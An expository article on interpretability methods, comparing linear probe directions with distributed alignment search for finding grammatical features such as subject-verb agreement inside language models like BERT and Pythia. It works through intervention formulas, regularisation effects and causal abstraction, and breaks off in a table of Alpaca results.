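# Distributed alignment search and probe directions for syntactic features in language models

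## Two ways to find a syntactic feature inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. To do this well in English, it has to distinguish "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", from "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The numbers the network computes between input and output, called activations, must therefore differ in a way that carries whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have two common ways of looking for that difference. Linear probing fits a simple classifier that predicts the feature (singular or plural) from the activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of the activations that changes the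 model's next word when a researcher swaps it between the two sentences. Both methods produce a direction in the space of activations, so their results can be compared.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

The models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. This vector has 128 entries in the smallest of the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data, and 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

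Because every layer communicates through this stream, it is also a bottleneck. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) conclude in *CausalGym*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that if a feature of the input affects the output, the residual stream must carry it at one token or more in every layer. The token can change between layers because attention, the part of a layer that copies information between tokens, moves features around. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, traced subject number through BERT, an older transformer that fills in a masked word instead of predicting the next one. They found it at the subject in the first layer, at the verb in the last, and often spread over several tokens in between. Any search for a "plural direction" is therefore specific to a layer and token, because a model has no single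 direction for number across all layers and tokens.

A direction here is a vector *a* of length one, and the dot product *x*·*a* is the value of an activation *x* along that direction. The claim that grammatical number lies along *a* means that singular and plural subjects give different values of *x*·*a*, whatever else the activation holds. There is no strong reason to expect the feature to sit in one particular coordinate because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the model would behave exactly the same if the whole residual stream were rotated together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

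The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions, and in its most general form it is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, on which some do. Against the strong version, it cites work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers on a spiral in models doing two-digit addition. The weak version is hard to refute, because each new feature and each new model needs its own test. The survey lists evidence that plurality has a direction, though that evidence comes from the final layer of Llama-2-7B. A search can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. In a small transformer trained on games of Othello, probes told black stones from white with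 only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

Arora and colleagues reason that one dimension should be enough for a syntactic feature with two values, but this is a working assumption. When Hao and Linzen altered subject number in BERT along two, four or eight directions at once, the effect on the verb was largest with eight.

### The constructions

Studying a feature requires sentences that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. Here, a minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in that feature and require different next words. The four pairs below come from CausalGym.

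| Construction | The two sentences | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The author / authors near the senators | is / are |
| Filler-gap dependency | I know that / what the uncle grabbed | him / . |
| Negative polarity item | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown | any / some |
| Garden-path sentence | While the students dressed, / dressed the comedian | was / for |

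In the agreement pair, the plural noun "senators" is a distractor. It is next to the verb in both sentences, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "are" both times.

In "The bagel, I liked", the verb "liked" has no object after it because "the bagel" at the front serves as its object. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, call the fronted phrase a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions also have filler-gap dependencies. In the pair above, "what" is a filler, so "grabbed" must go without an object and the sentence can end there. With "that" there is no filler, and "grabbed" still needs its object. The dependency can stretch over many words and several clauses, so linguists have long used it to test whether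 a learner has learned more than local word statistics.

A negative polarity item is a word such as "any" or "ever" that needs a negative (or similar) context. "The consultant has shown any" is ungrammatical, while "No consultant has shown any" can begin a grammatical sentence. Negative contexts don't exclude "some" in the same way, and using it after "No consultant" is odd at worst.

In a garden-path sentence, the reader settles on one structure and has to revise it later. With the comma, "the comedian" begins the main clause, and a verb such as "was" should follow. Without the comma, the reader tends to take "the comedian" as the person the students dressed, and "for" becomes a natural continuation. Because "was" is still grammatical without the comma, this pair tests a preference between two readings.

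CausalGym has 29 such tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of test suites for language models. SyntaxGym compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones and has fewer than fifty items per suite. Arora and colleagues kept only the grammatical sentences, because they wanted to know how differences in the input change a model's output, and turned each suite into a template that yields hundreds of pairs. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to fifteen languages, with Italian pairs such as "L'uomo / Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" followed by "è" or "sono". Chinese has no agreement pair because it has no grammatical number.

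### Decodable and used

A feature is decodable at some layer and token if a classifier can predict it from the activation there. The model uses the feature if its output depends on it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction for number in BERT. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if a classifier can exploit it but the model does not rely on it. They argue that a feature must be decodable for the model to use it, but that decodability does not establish use. A model cannot use information that its activations lack, but an activation may contain plenty of information that does not affect the output.

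Their own results suggest how that can happen. Their probes could remove nearly all uncertainty about a noun's number using its activation at any layer of BERT. Further experiments showed that information about number moves from the noun to the verb between the third and eighth layers. After that, number is still just as decodable from the noun's activation, but the verb form probably no longer depends on the number encoded there.

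More generally, high accuracy does not single out a direction, because many planes can separate a few hundred points in a space of several thousand dimensions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, and that accuracy alone does not show which of them, if any, the model uses.

A model can also seem to use a feature where a probe can barely decode it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the activations of image patches that contained objects changed the model's count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from those patches. In the final layers, the probe read the count easily, but changing the patches did not affect the model's answer. These results need not contradict Lasri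 and colleagues, because each patch probably contributed its own object to a total that the model had not yet computed. Changing a patch could then change the final count before any patch encoded it.

Only an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activation and checking the output, can show that a model uses a feature. Hao and Linzen, for example, used probes to find the number directions in BERT, then moved the activations to the opposite side so that later layers should process a singular subject as plural. When they did this at every token in the eighth layer, BERT's accuracy at choosing the right verb form fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Erasing number would have brought accuracy down only to about 50%, so the much lower result means that the change supplied the opposite number.

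Probing and DAS train a direction for different goals. A probe's direction is the weight vector of a classifier fitted to predict the feature. The fitting does not use the model's later layers. DAS keeps the model fixed and adjusts the direction by gradient descent so that replacing one sentence's value along it with another's makes the model predict the other sentence's next word. This objective does not reward the direction for separating singular from plural activations cleanly.

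### Swapping a value along one direction

Whatever method supplied the direction, the same intervention can test it. Take a minimal pair and call one sentence the base and the other the source. The model processes the base, and at one token and one layer the researcher replaces the base activation's value along *a* with the source's value and leaves the rest alone. With *b* for the base activation and *s* for the source activation, the new activation is

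*b* + ((*s* − *b*)·*a*) *a*

The two sentences in the one-dimensional swap may have different numbers of tokens, so Arora and colleagues match them at the last token of each region of the template.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with *b* = (1, 3) and *s* = (5, 3). The difference *s* − *b* is (4, 0). If *a* = (1, 0), the swap raises the value along *a* by 4 and gives (5, 3), the source activation. If *a* = (0, 1), the two sentences have the same value along *a*, so the swap changes nothing.

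Now let *a* = (0.6, 0.8). The source and base differ along *a* by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and adding 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92) to the base gives (2.44, 4.92). This new activation has the source's value along *a*, 5.4, as the formula requires. But its second coordinate is 4.92, and it was 3 for both sentences. The model did not compute this activation for either sentence, and the later layers may respond to it in ways that neither sentence would cause.

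The vector *a* must have length one. A fitted classifier's weight vector can have any length. If it were (3, 4), which points the same way as (0.6, 0.8), the formula would give (37, 51), a change 25 times too large. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) write the swap with an explicit unit vector in *Pretty Linear Liars*, for that reason or a similar one. The CausalGym formula does not specify the length.

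The cruder alternative is the full swap, which replaces the whole base activation with the source activation at that token and layer. It transfers every difference between the two activations, so one might expect it to have the largest effect of any swap there. It still leaves the other tokens with their base activations. For instance, a full swap at "author" after the last layer would have no effect, because the model predicts the next word from the final token's activation alone.

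### Scoring the effect

To measure how far a swap moves the model, Arora and colleagues use the log odds-ratio. It compares the probabilities of two words, the one the base calls for and the one the source calls for, before and after the intervention:

ln [ (p(base word) / p(source word)) before × (p(source word) / p(base word)) after ]

The model's input is the base sentence in both cases. Suppose the base is "The author near the senators", and the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1. After a swap with the plural sentence, "is" has 0.2 and "are" has 0.6. The odds have gone from 8 to 1 for "is" to 3 to 1 for "are", so the score is ln(8 × 3) = ln 24, about 3.2. A swap with no effect scores 0, and a swap that raises the odds of "is" over "are" scores below 0.

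The score can be positive even if the model has not changed its answer. If the swap had left both words at 0.4, the score would be ln 8, about 2.1, but the model would have no preference between them. In this example, only scores above 2.1 mean that the model's preference has reversed. This threshold depends on the model's initial confidence, so raw scores are hard to compare between tasks. The score also ignores every other word. If the swap had damaged the model so badly that "is" fell to 0.02 and "are" to 0.06, with the remaining 0.92 on unrelated words, the score would again be ln 24.

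The toy activations also show how the two goals could lead to different directions. The values of *b* and *s* are 1 and 5 along (1, 0), and 3 and 5.4 along (0.6, 0.8), so a classifier with a suitable threshold can tell them apart on either direction. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate. Swapping along (1, 0) moves that coordinate from 1 to 5, while swapping along (0.6, 0.8) moves it only to 2.44, a little over a third of the way. A probe could settle on either direction, depending on the other sentences in its training data and how it is fitted, whereas DAS would tend to select (1, 0) because swapping along it has a larger effect on the output. In real models, which have thousands of dimensions and later layers that respond to many of them, is the direction that best predicts a syntactic feature also the one that best changes what the model does with it?

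## The case for directions learned by a classifier

A probe's training does not use the model's output. If a swap along the probe's direction still turns "is" into "are", that effect cannot come from the training, and the most likely explanation is that the model relies on something close to that direction. A DAS direction supports this inference less directly, because DAS trains it to change the next word. CausalGym (Arora and colleagues) compares seven methods, and only DAS has a causal training objective.

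A random direction scored at most 0.05 on the log odds-ratio for every Pythia model in the benchmark, so a classifier's direction that scores well above that has captured something specific that a random direction does not.

### Three formulas

Take a set of training activations at one layer and token, each with the label "plural" or "singular". In CausalGym the labels come from the sentence template, so they record what the grammar requires even where the model would choose the wrong verb. Write μ₁ for the average of the plural activations and μ₂ for the average of the singular ones. The mean-difference direction is

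*a* = μ₁ − μ₂

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also uses the spread around those averages. It assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that the two clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. Under that assumption the best possible classifier has the weight vector

*a* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Logistic regression, the usual probe, makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It models the probability of the label directly,

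p(plural | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *c*))

and chooses the weights *w* and the constant *c* that make the training labels as probable as possible. The probe direction is *w*. The constant only shifts the boundary between the classes, so the swap ignores it. All three vectors need rescaling to length one before a swap. Their sign does not matter, because *a* appears twice in the swap formula and the two signs cancel.

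### Why the best predictor can be a poor lever

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the plural average exceeds the singular average by 2 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. The class averages are therefore one standard deviation apart on both coordinates, so a classifier learns as much from one as from the other. Suppose also that the later layers respond only to the first coordinate.

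LDA divides each difference by the variance, which gives (2/4, 0.2/0.04) = (0.5, 5). Scaled to length one, this is about (0.10, 0.995), which points almost entirely along the coordinate that the later layers ignore. Suppose the activations of a base and a source differ by exactly (2, 0.2). The full swap moves the first coordinate by 2, and so does the mean-difference swap, because the whole difference lies along the mean-difference direction. Along the LDA direction, the activations differ by only about 0.40, so the swap moves the first coordinate by 0.40 × 0.10, or about 0.04, which is 2% as far as the full swap moves it.

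With the best threshold, LDA classifies about 76% of activations correctly, and the mean-difference direction about 69%. LDA predicts better because it makes full use of a small difference on a coordinate with little noise. The effect of an intervention, however, depends on how far the swap moves the quantity that later layers respond to, regardless of how noisy that quantity is.

A classifier may even put weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the feature. Suppose the first coordinate holds grammatical number plus noise, and the second holds only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise, so the best predictor is (1, −1). If a base and source differ by (2, 0), a swap along this direction changes the base by (1, −1). The first coordinate moves only halfway to the source's value, and the second moves to a value that neither sentence produced.

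The derivation in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a 2014 result by Haufe and colleagues. They distinguished a classifier's filter, the weights that extract a feature, from its pattern, the direction in which activations move when the feature changes. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the activations gives the pattern, which for LDA is again the mean difference. In the example above, multiplying (0.5, 5) by the variances 4 and 0.04 gives back (2, 0.2).

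In real models, the gap between a probe's filter (its weight vector) and its pattern can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares directions for 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It uses the cosine between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99 in both models, while the weight vector and the pattern had a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The weight vector was also less stable than the mean difference. When each probe was trained five times on different portions of the data, the two least similar weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference.

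*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. The logistic regression and mean-difference directions had an average cosine of 0.99 (Llama) and 0.98 (Qwen) for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The paper attributes the 0.80 to greater overlap between the classes, which makes the boundary rotate to keep its accuracy. Neither set of probes concerned syntax. Given both results, it is unsafe to assume that the probe direction for a new feature will be nearly the same as the mean difference, or that it will be very different.

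Emneby and colleagues analyse the same problem in least-squares probes, which fit the feature's value with a linear formula. They describe activations by their principal directions, perpendicular axes on which the coordinates are uncorrelated. On each axis, the least-squares weight is the covariance between the coordinate and the feature, divided by the coordinate's variance. An axis along which activations hardly vary can therefore receive a large weight even if the covariance is tiny. Their theory concerns unregularised probes, and regularisation changes the result considerably.

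### What regularisation does to the direction

L2 regularisation adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖*w*‖² to the quantity that logistic regression minimises, so that large weights count against the fit. The coefficient λ sets how much they count. Code plural as *y* = +1 and singular as *y* = −1. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for *n* training activations,

λ*w* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *e*ᵢ *x*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label for activation *x*ᵢ. The weight vector is thus a sum of the plural activations minus a sum of the singular ones, and each activation counts in proportion to how badly the probe classifies it. If λ is small, the probe classifies most activations with confidence, and a few hard cases near the boundary determine the direction. If λ is very large, the weights shrink until the probe gives every activation a probability near one half. All activations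 then count equally, and with equal numbers of plurals and singulars

*w* ≈ (μ₁ − μ₂) / (4λ)

which is the mean difference up to scale.

The two-coordinate example shows how fast this can happen. The corresponding change to LDA is to add a constant to every variance before dividing, which increases a variance of 0.04 by a far larger proportion than a variance of 4.

| Constant added to each variance | How far the LDA swap moves the first coordinate |
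|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 1.99 |

The tuning experiments in CausalGym fit this account. Arora and colleagues tried different penalties on their three smallest models and measured the log odds-ratio, averaged over all tasks. On pythia-70m, a probe without a penalty scored 1.72. With L2 regularisation, the score rose to 1.87, 2.08, 2.38 and 2.70 as λ increased from 1 to 1,000 in factors of ten, then fell to 2.57 at 10,000. L1 regularisation, which tends to set most weights to exactly zero, lowered the score to 0.75 at λ = 1 and reduced it further at stronger penalties. This drop would be expected if grammatical number is not confined to a few coordinates. Arora and colleagues leave open why L2 helps, noting only that earlier work found it also raised probes' selectivity, their advantage over a task with arbitrary labels.

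The algebra is a likely but incomplete explanation, because the strongest penalty never scored best. As the penalty increased on pythia-14m, the score peaked at 1.18 and then fell to 1.05, close to the 1.04 that the mean difference scored in the main benchmark. On pythia-31m it peaked at 2.26 and fell to 1.90, against 1.80 for the mean difference. These comparisons are rough because the tuning and the benchmark used different test sentences. Stronger penalties were apparently turning the probes into the mean difference, which lowered their scores a little. A mean difference computed from a few hundred sentences also reflects accidental differences in the other words, and a moderately regularised probe may suppress some of these.

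These experiments also weaken the claim that a probe is fitted without using the model's output. Arora and colleagues chose the penalty by its causal effect, and for models larger than pythia-70m they report the better of two settings. Choosing among a few settings uses much less information about the output than adjusting 512 numbers by gradient descent, as DAS does on pythia-70m, but it still uses some. The claim is strictly true only for the mean difference, which has no setting to tune.

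LDA also requires the researcher to estimate Σ, which is unknown. CausalGym supplies 400 training sentences for each task. Once the two averages are subtracted, 400 activations can vary in at most 398 directions, but the activations of pythia-70m have 512 dimensions. The estimated matrix therefore has no inverse, and the software has to drop or adjust some directions before it can divide. In the 128 dimensions of pythia-14m an inverse can exist, but a small sample tends to underestimate the smallest variances, and LDA divides by those. LDA barely beat random directions in the benchmark. It did no better on pythia-14m than on pythia-70m, so the missing inverse is probably not the whole explanation.

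### Erasing and reversing number in BERT

Before CausalGym, two studies of BERT had used probe directions to intervene on grammatical number. Lasri and colleagues masked the verb in Wikipedia sentences and tested whether BERT gave a higher probability to the form that agreed with the subject, such as "goes" over "go". They fitted a logistic probe for number, deleted each activation's component along the probe's weight vector, and repeated both steps on what remained until no linear probe could recover number. A single probe might find a quiet coordinate that BERT doesn't use, as LDA did in the example, but repetition eventually removes the loud coordinate as well. Erasing number from nouns required removing between 17 and 70 of BERT's 768 dimensions, depending on the layer.

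Erasing grammatical number at the subject noun lowered accuracy on the verb by 27 to 32 percentage points in layers 0 to 5, by 9 points in layer 7 and not at all from layer 9 on. Erasing it at the masked verb lowered accuracy by at most 4 points up to layer 8, but by 29 and 33 points in layers 10 and 11. Deleting as many random directions reduced it by at most 6 points at the word embeddings, before the first layer, and by at most 1 point anywhere else. The large drops in accuracy therefore came from the particular directions the probes had found.

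Nouns and verbs needed separate probes. Erasing the noun directions at the masked verb had almost no effect, and the same was true of erasing the verb directions at the noun. Lasri and colleagues also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together, which classified number perfectly for nouns, verbs and masked verbs. Erasing its directions harmed BERT's performance at the noun but had little effect at the masked verb, so BERT hardly used those directions for masked verbs despite the probe's accuracy.

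Hao and Linzen, who reversed grammatical number instead of erasing it, also found their directions by repeated probing, using 4,000 activations of main subjects. They took the activation's value along each direction and subtracted α times that value. Setting α = 1 erases the value, and α = 2 flips its sign without changing its size. Their main results use eight directions and α = 5, which flips the sign of each value and quadruples its size.

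The reversal worked best where the number information was. In sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the subject shows its number, and changing the subject's activation alone brought accuracy close to zero in layers 0 to 6. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows the subject's number. Changing the subject alone, or the subject and "admires" together, had no effect there, but changing every token did. In layers 10 to 12, the subject's directions had no effect anywhere. When Hao and Linzen fitted new probes to activations at the masked verb, the reversal at layer 12 brought accuracy down to 7.6%. Their main results were similar on 25 versions of BERT with different random starting weights.

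There are two reasons for caution about the size of these effects. Hao and Linzen tried three values of α and three numbers of directions and focused on the combination with the greatest impact, so the model's output influenced the choice of edit here too, although every combination gave qualitatively similar results. Multiplying a value by −4 may also produce activations that BERT never computes for any sentence, whereas a swap takes its new value along the changed direction from a real sentence. Hao and Linzen did check for general damage by applying the edit to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before, while the same edit along eight random directions raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts words, by a factor of 52.8 on average.

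Both studies changed several directions at once, in one kind of model. They show that classifiers can find a small part of BERT's activations that controls agreement, but not whether a single probe direction can control it. A negative result would be hard to interpret because, as Hao and Linzen concede, a failed reversal could mean that BERT uses a linear encoding their probes missed.

### Edits fitted to activations in newer models

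Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) provide more recent evidence on number in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set, here 32 times the length of the activation. Like a probe, a sparse autoencoder has no access to the next word during training, and it also uses no labels. In Pythia-70m they found directions that correspond to "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". Removing these directions from plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural ones. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

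Directions for the singular were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that Pythia-70m marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. A linear probe could not have revealed this, because it has one weight vector for both classes. They also found that altering some of the directions that mark plural nouns did not affect the verb. This is the distinction Lasri and colleagues draw between functional and spurious encodings, found here in a model of the kind CausalGym tests.

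Most of this literature studies grammatical number. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) instead studies tense and aspect, combining probes with edits applied while the model writes a whole sentence. It notes that earlier work of this type mostly targeted meaning, such as sentiment, and left grammatical categories underexplored.

The most ambitious edits of this type change the structure of a sentence. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced this technique, called constituent surgery, on a recurrent network, an older type that reads its input one step at a time. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply it to large language models. They hypothesize that an activation is approximately a sum of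 vectors, one for each pairing of a word with its role in the sentence, such as "polite" with the role of adjective to the object. They fit these vectors to minimize the mean squared error between the sums and the model's real activations. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, they subtract the vector for "polite" as object adjective and add the vector for "polite" as subject adjective. If the hypothesis is right, the model should continue as though it had read the altered sentence.

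This method predicts activations from features and is closely related to the mean difference. With a single two-valued feature, the least-squares fit assigns each value the average activation of its class, and the edit from singular to plural adds exactly μ₁ − μ₂. A probe instead predicts the feature from the activation, which is why it divides by the noise. McCoy and colleagues note that DAS trains for successful interventions, whereas training in their method tests a hypothesis about the activations, and successful interventions follow if that hypothesis is correct.

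Across 31 types of edit in six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, code and language, GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave the intended output in 90.3% of cases on average. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded in 98.0% of cases, moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%, and moving a relative clause in 95.8%, although moving a relative clause also requires a verb in the output to change from singular to plural. Edits that followed the linear order of the words instead of the sentence's structure mostly failed. Many structural edits confined to the activations of the words being moved also failed, whereas replacing one word with another usually worked even when the edit changed only that word's activations. Information about structure seems to be spread over more tokens than information about which word is present.

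The 90.3% success rate can't be compared with a log odds-ratio from a one-dimensional swap. The edits to GPT-OSS changed activations at every layer and token the hypothesis specified, and the researchers had to supply the list of possible roles. They also chose between competing lists partly by checking whether the model still answered correctly when the fitted sums of vectors replaced its own activations. But the individual vectors were fitted only to activations, as a probe's weights are.

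## The case for directions trained on their causal effect

The argument for DAS is that if only an intervention can show that a model uses a feature, researchers should also search for the feature by intervening. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, object to probing and other purely observational methods because nothing guarantees that their results reflect the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. In the two-coordinate example, for instance, LDA chooses a coordinate that the later layers don't use.

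### Causal abstraction

DAS comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a small, readable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a neural network. For subject-verb agreement, this algorithm, called the high-level causal model, needs only one intermediate variable. It reads the sentence, sets the variable to "singular" or "plural", and uses only that variable to pick "is" or "are". An alignment assigns the variable to a part of the network, such as one direction in the third-layer activation at the subject's last token.

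To test the alignment, researchers make the same change in the algorithm and in the network. With "The author near the senators" as the base and "The authors near the senators" as the source, they set the algorithm's variable to the value it has for the source, and the algorithm outputs "are". In the network, they swap the base's value along the direction for the source's. Together these changes are an interchange intervention, which succeeds if the network also outputs "are". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of base and source pairs for which it succeeds. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They count the algorithm as an exact abstraction of the network only if the two outputs agree for every input and every intervention. Real networks rarely meet this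 standard, so IIA measures how close they come. Unlike the log odds-ratio, IIA does not increase when a swap weakens the model's preference without reversing it.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the activations. The researcher also has to choose a label to train a probe, but the high-level model additionally specifies how the label should affect the output.

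### Why neurons are the wrong place to look

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for directions with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "and". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The first layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two neurons' activations sum to more than 1.8. The input (false, true) gives the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (true, true) gives (0.60, 1.28). The obvious algorithm for "and" has two variables, one for each input.

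Suppose each variable is aligned with one neuron. The base input is (false, true), the source input is (true, true), and the intervention transfers the first variable. The algorithm then has two true inputs, so it outputs "true". In the network, replacing the first neuron's value gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". Swapping the value along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which is the first axis rotated by 20 degrees, gives (0.60, 1.28) instead. This adds up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With both variables aligned to rotated axes, every interchange intervention succeeds. No assignment of variables to single neurons could have worked perfectly, because each neuron's value depends on both inputs.

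The faulty alignment would still score well on average. For the first variable, only the pair above fails out of the sixteen possible combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 94%.

### The algorithm

We don't know the right angle in a real model beforehand, and we can't try every angle in thousands of dimensions. DAS finds the right one by gradient descent. The procedure for subject number and a single direction is as follows.

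1. Freeze all the model's weights, choose a layer and a token, and start from a random direction *a* of length one.
2. Draw a base and a source sentence, run the model on both, and keep the source's activation.
3. Replace the base activation's value along *a* with the source's value, and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model now gives to the word the algorithm calls for. If the model gives "are" 0.1, the loss is 2.30. At 0.6 it is 0.51.
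5. Change *a* slightly in the way that lowers the loss, rescale it to length one, and go on to the next pair.

In agreement pairs, the word in step 4 is the source's next word, because number is the only variable. In general, the high-level model determines the word. For example, if the "and" network has (true, false) as its base and (true, true) as its source, transferring the first variable should leave the answer at "false", although the source's answer is "true". Training on such pairs penalises a direction that transfers more than the intended variable.

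The gradient in step 5 shows what DAS has access to and a probe lacks. Write *d* for *s* − *b*, the difference between the source and base activations, and *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered activation. The gradient with respect to *a* is

(*g*·*a*) *d* + (*d*·*a*) *g*

A probe's training data contain the information in *d*, since they show how activations differ between singular and plural sentences. The vector *g* depends on the later layers, which probe training does not use. In the two-coordinate example *d* was (2, 0.2), and since the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, *g* might be (−1, 0). Suppose DAS starts at the LDA direction, (0.10, 0.995). The gradient is about (−0.60, −0.02), and descent moves against it, so the first update turns the direction towards the first coordinate.

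### Subspaces and Boundless DAS

A single direction may not be enough. A feature with many values, such as the language people speak in a city, is hard to lay out along one line, and the days of the week form a circle in some models. DAS can therefore learn a subspace, the set of all combinations of *k* perpendicular directions. If *A* is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the swap becomes

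*b* + *AA*ᵀ(*s* − *b*)

The original method learns a whole rotation matrix, swaps the first *k* coordinates of the rotated activation and rotates the result back. With *k* = 1 this swaps a single dimension, and with *k* equal to the length of the activation it swaps the full activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as ordinary activation patching in a learned coordinate system, where some coordinates hold the algorithm's variables and the rest hold activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

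The researcher must choose *k*, and for an activation of 1,024 numbers a thorough search would mean 1,024 training runs. Boundless DAS, the version that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the size together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate *i* a weight between 0 and 1. For a variable that occupies the first coordinates up to a boundary *c*, the weight is

*m*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^((*i* − *c*)/β))

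and the new value of the coordinate is (1 − *m*ᵢ) times the base's value plus *m*ᵢ times the source's. Gradient descent can move *c* because the weights change smoothly with it. The temperature β falls during training and sharpens the boundary. If *c* is 100, coordinate 90 has a weight of 0.73 when β is 10 and of more than 0.999 when β is 1. For the final test, each weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

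### The founding experiments

Geiger and colleagues first used DAS on small networks trained on a task from developmental psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both true. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second does. In the first layer of a network with 16 hidden neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 0.88 with one dimension per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. In the second and third layers, DAS stayed close to the chance level of 0.50, probably because the network had already combined the two variables. These figures are the best of three runs on the training data, so they show what the search can fit but don't show how well the result generalises.

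An alternative algorithm whose only variable is the identity of the first object scored about 0.5. Geiger and colleagues also tried to find the first object's identity inside the subspace for "the first pair matches", but scored only 0.51. The network seems to have computed the relation itself without keeping the objects' identities.

The same check came out differently in their second experiment, which used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, as in "in a taxi" and "in a car". A negation in the sentences reverses the answer. DAS found a perfect alignment in the ninth layer, with 256 dimensions for negation and another 256 for whether one word entails the other. But the entailment subspace split almost perfectly (0.98) into two parts, one for the identity of each word. BERT had stored the identities of both words,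 and swapping both had the same effect as swapping the relation between them. So even with a perfect IIA, it can be unclear which variable a subspace holds. The same could happen with subject number, since a subspace that carried the entire subject noun would change the verb just as well as one that carried only its number.

Wu and colleagues then moved to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. They prompted it to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, and it got 85% of cases right. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone were not enough to distinguish them.

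| Algorithm | Variable that the swap transfers | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

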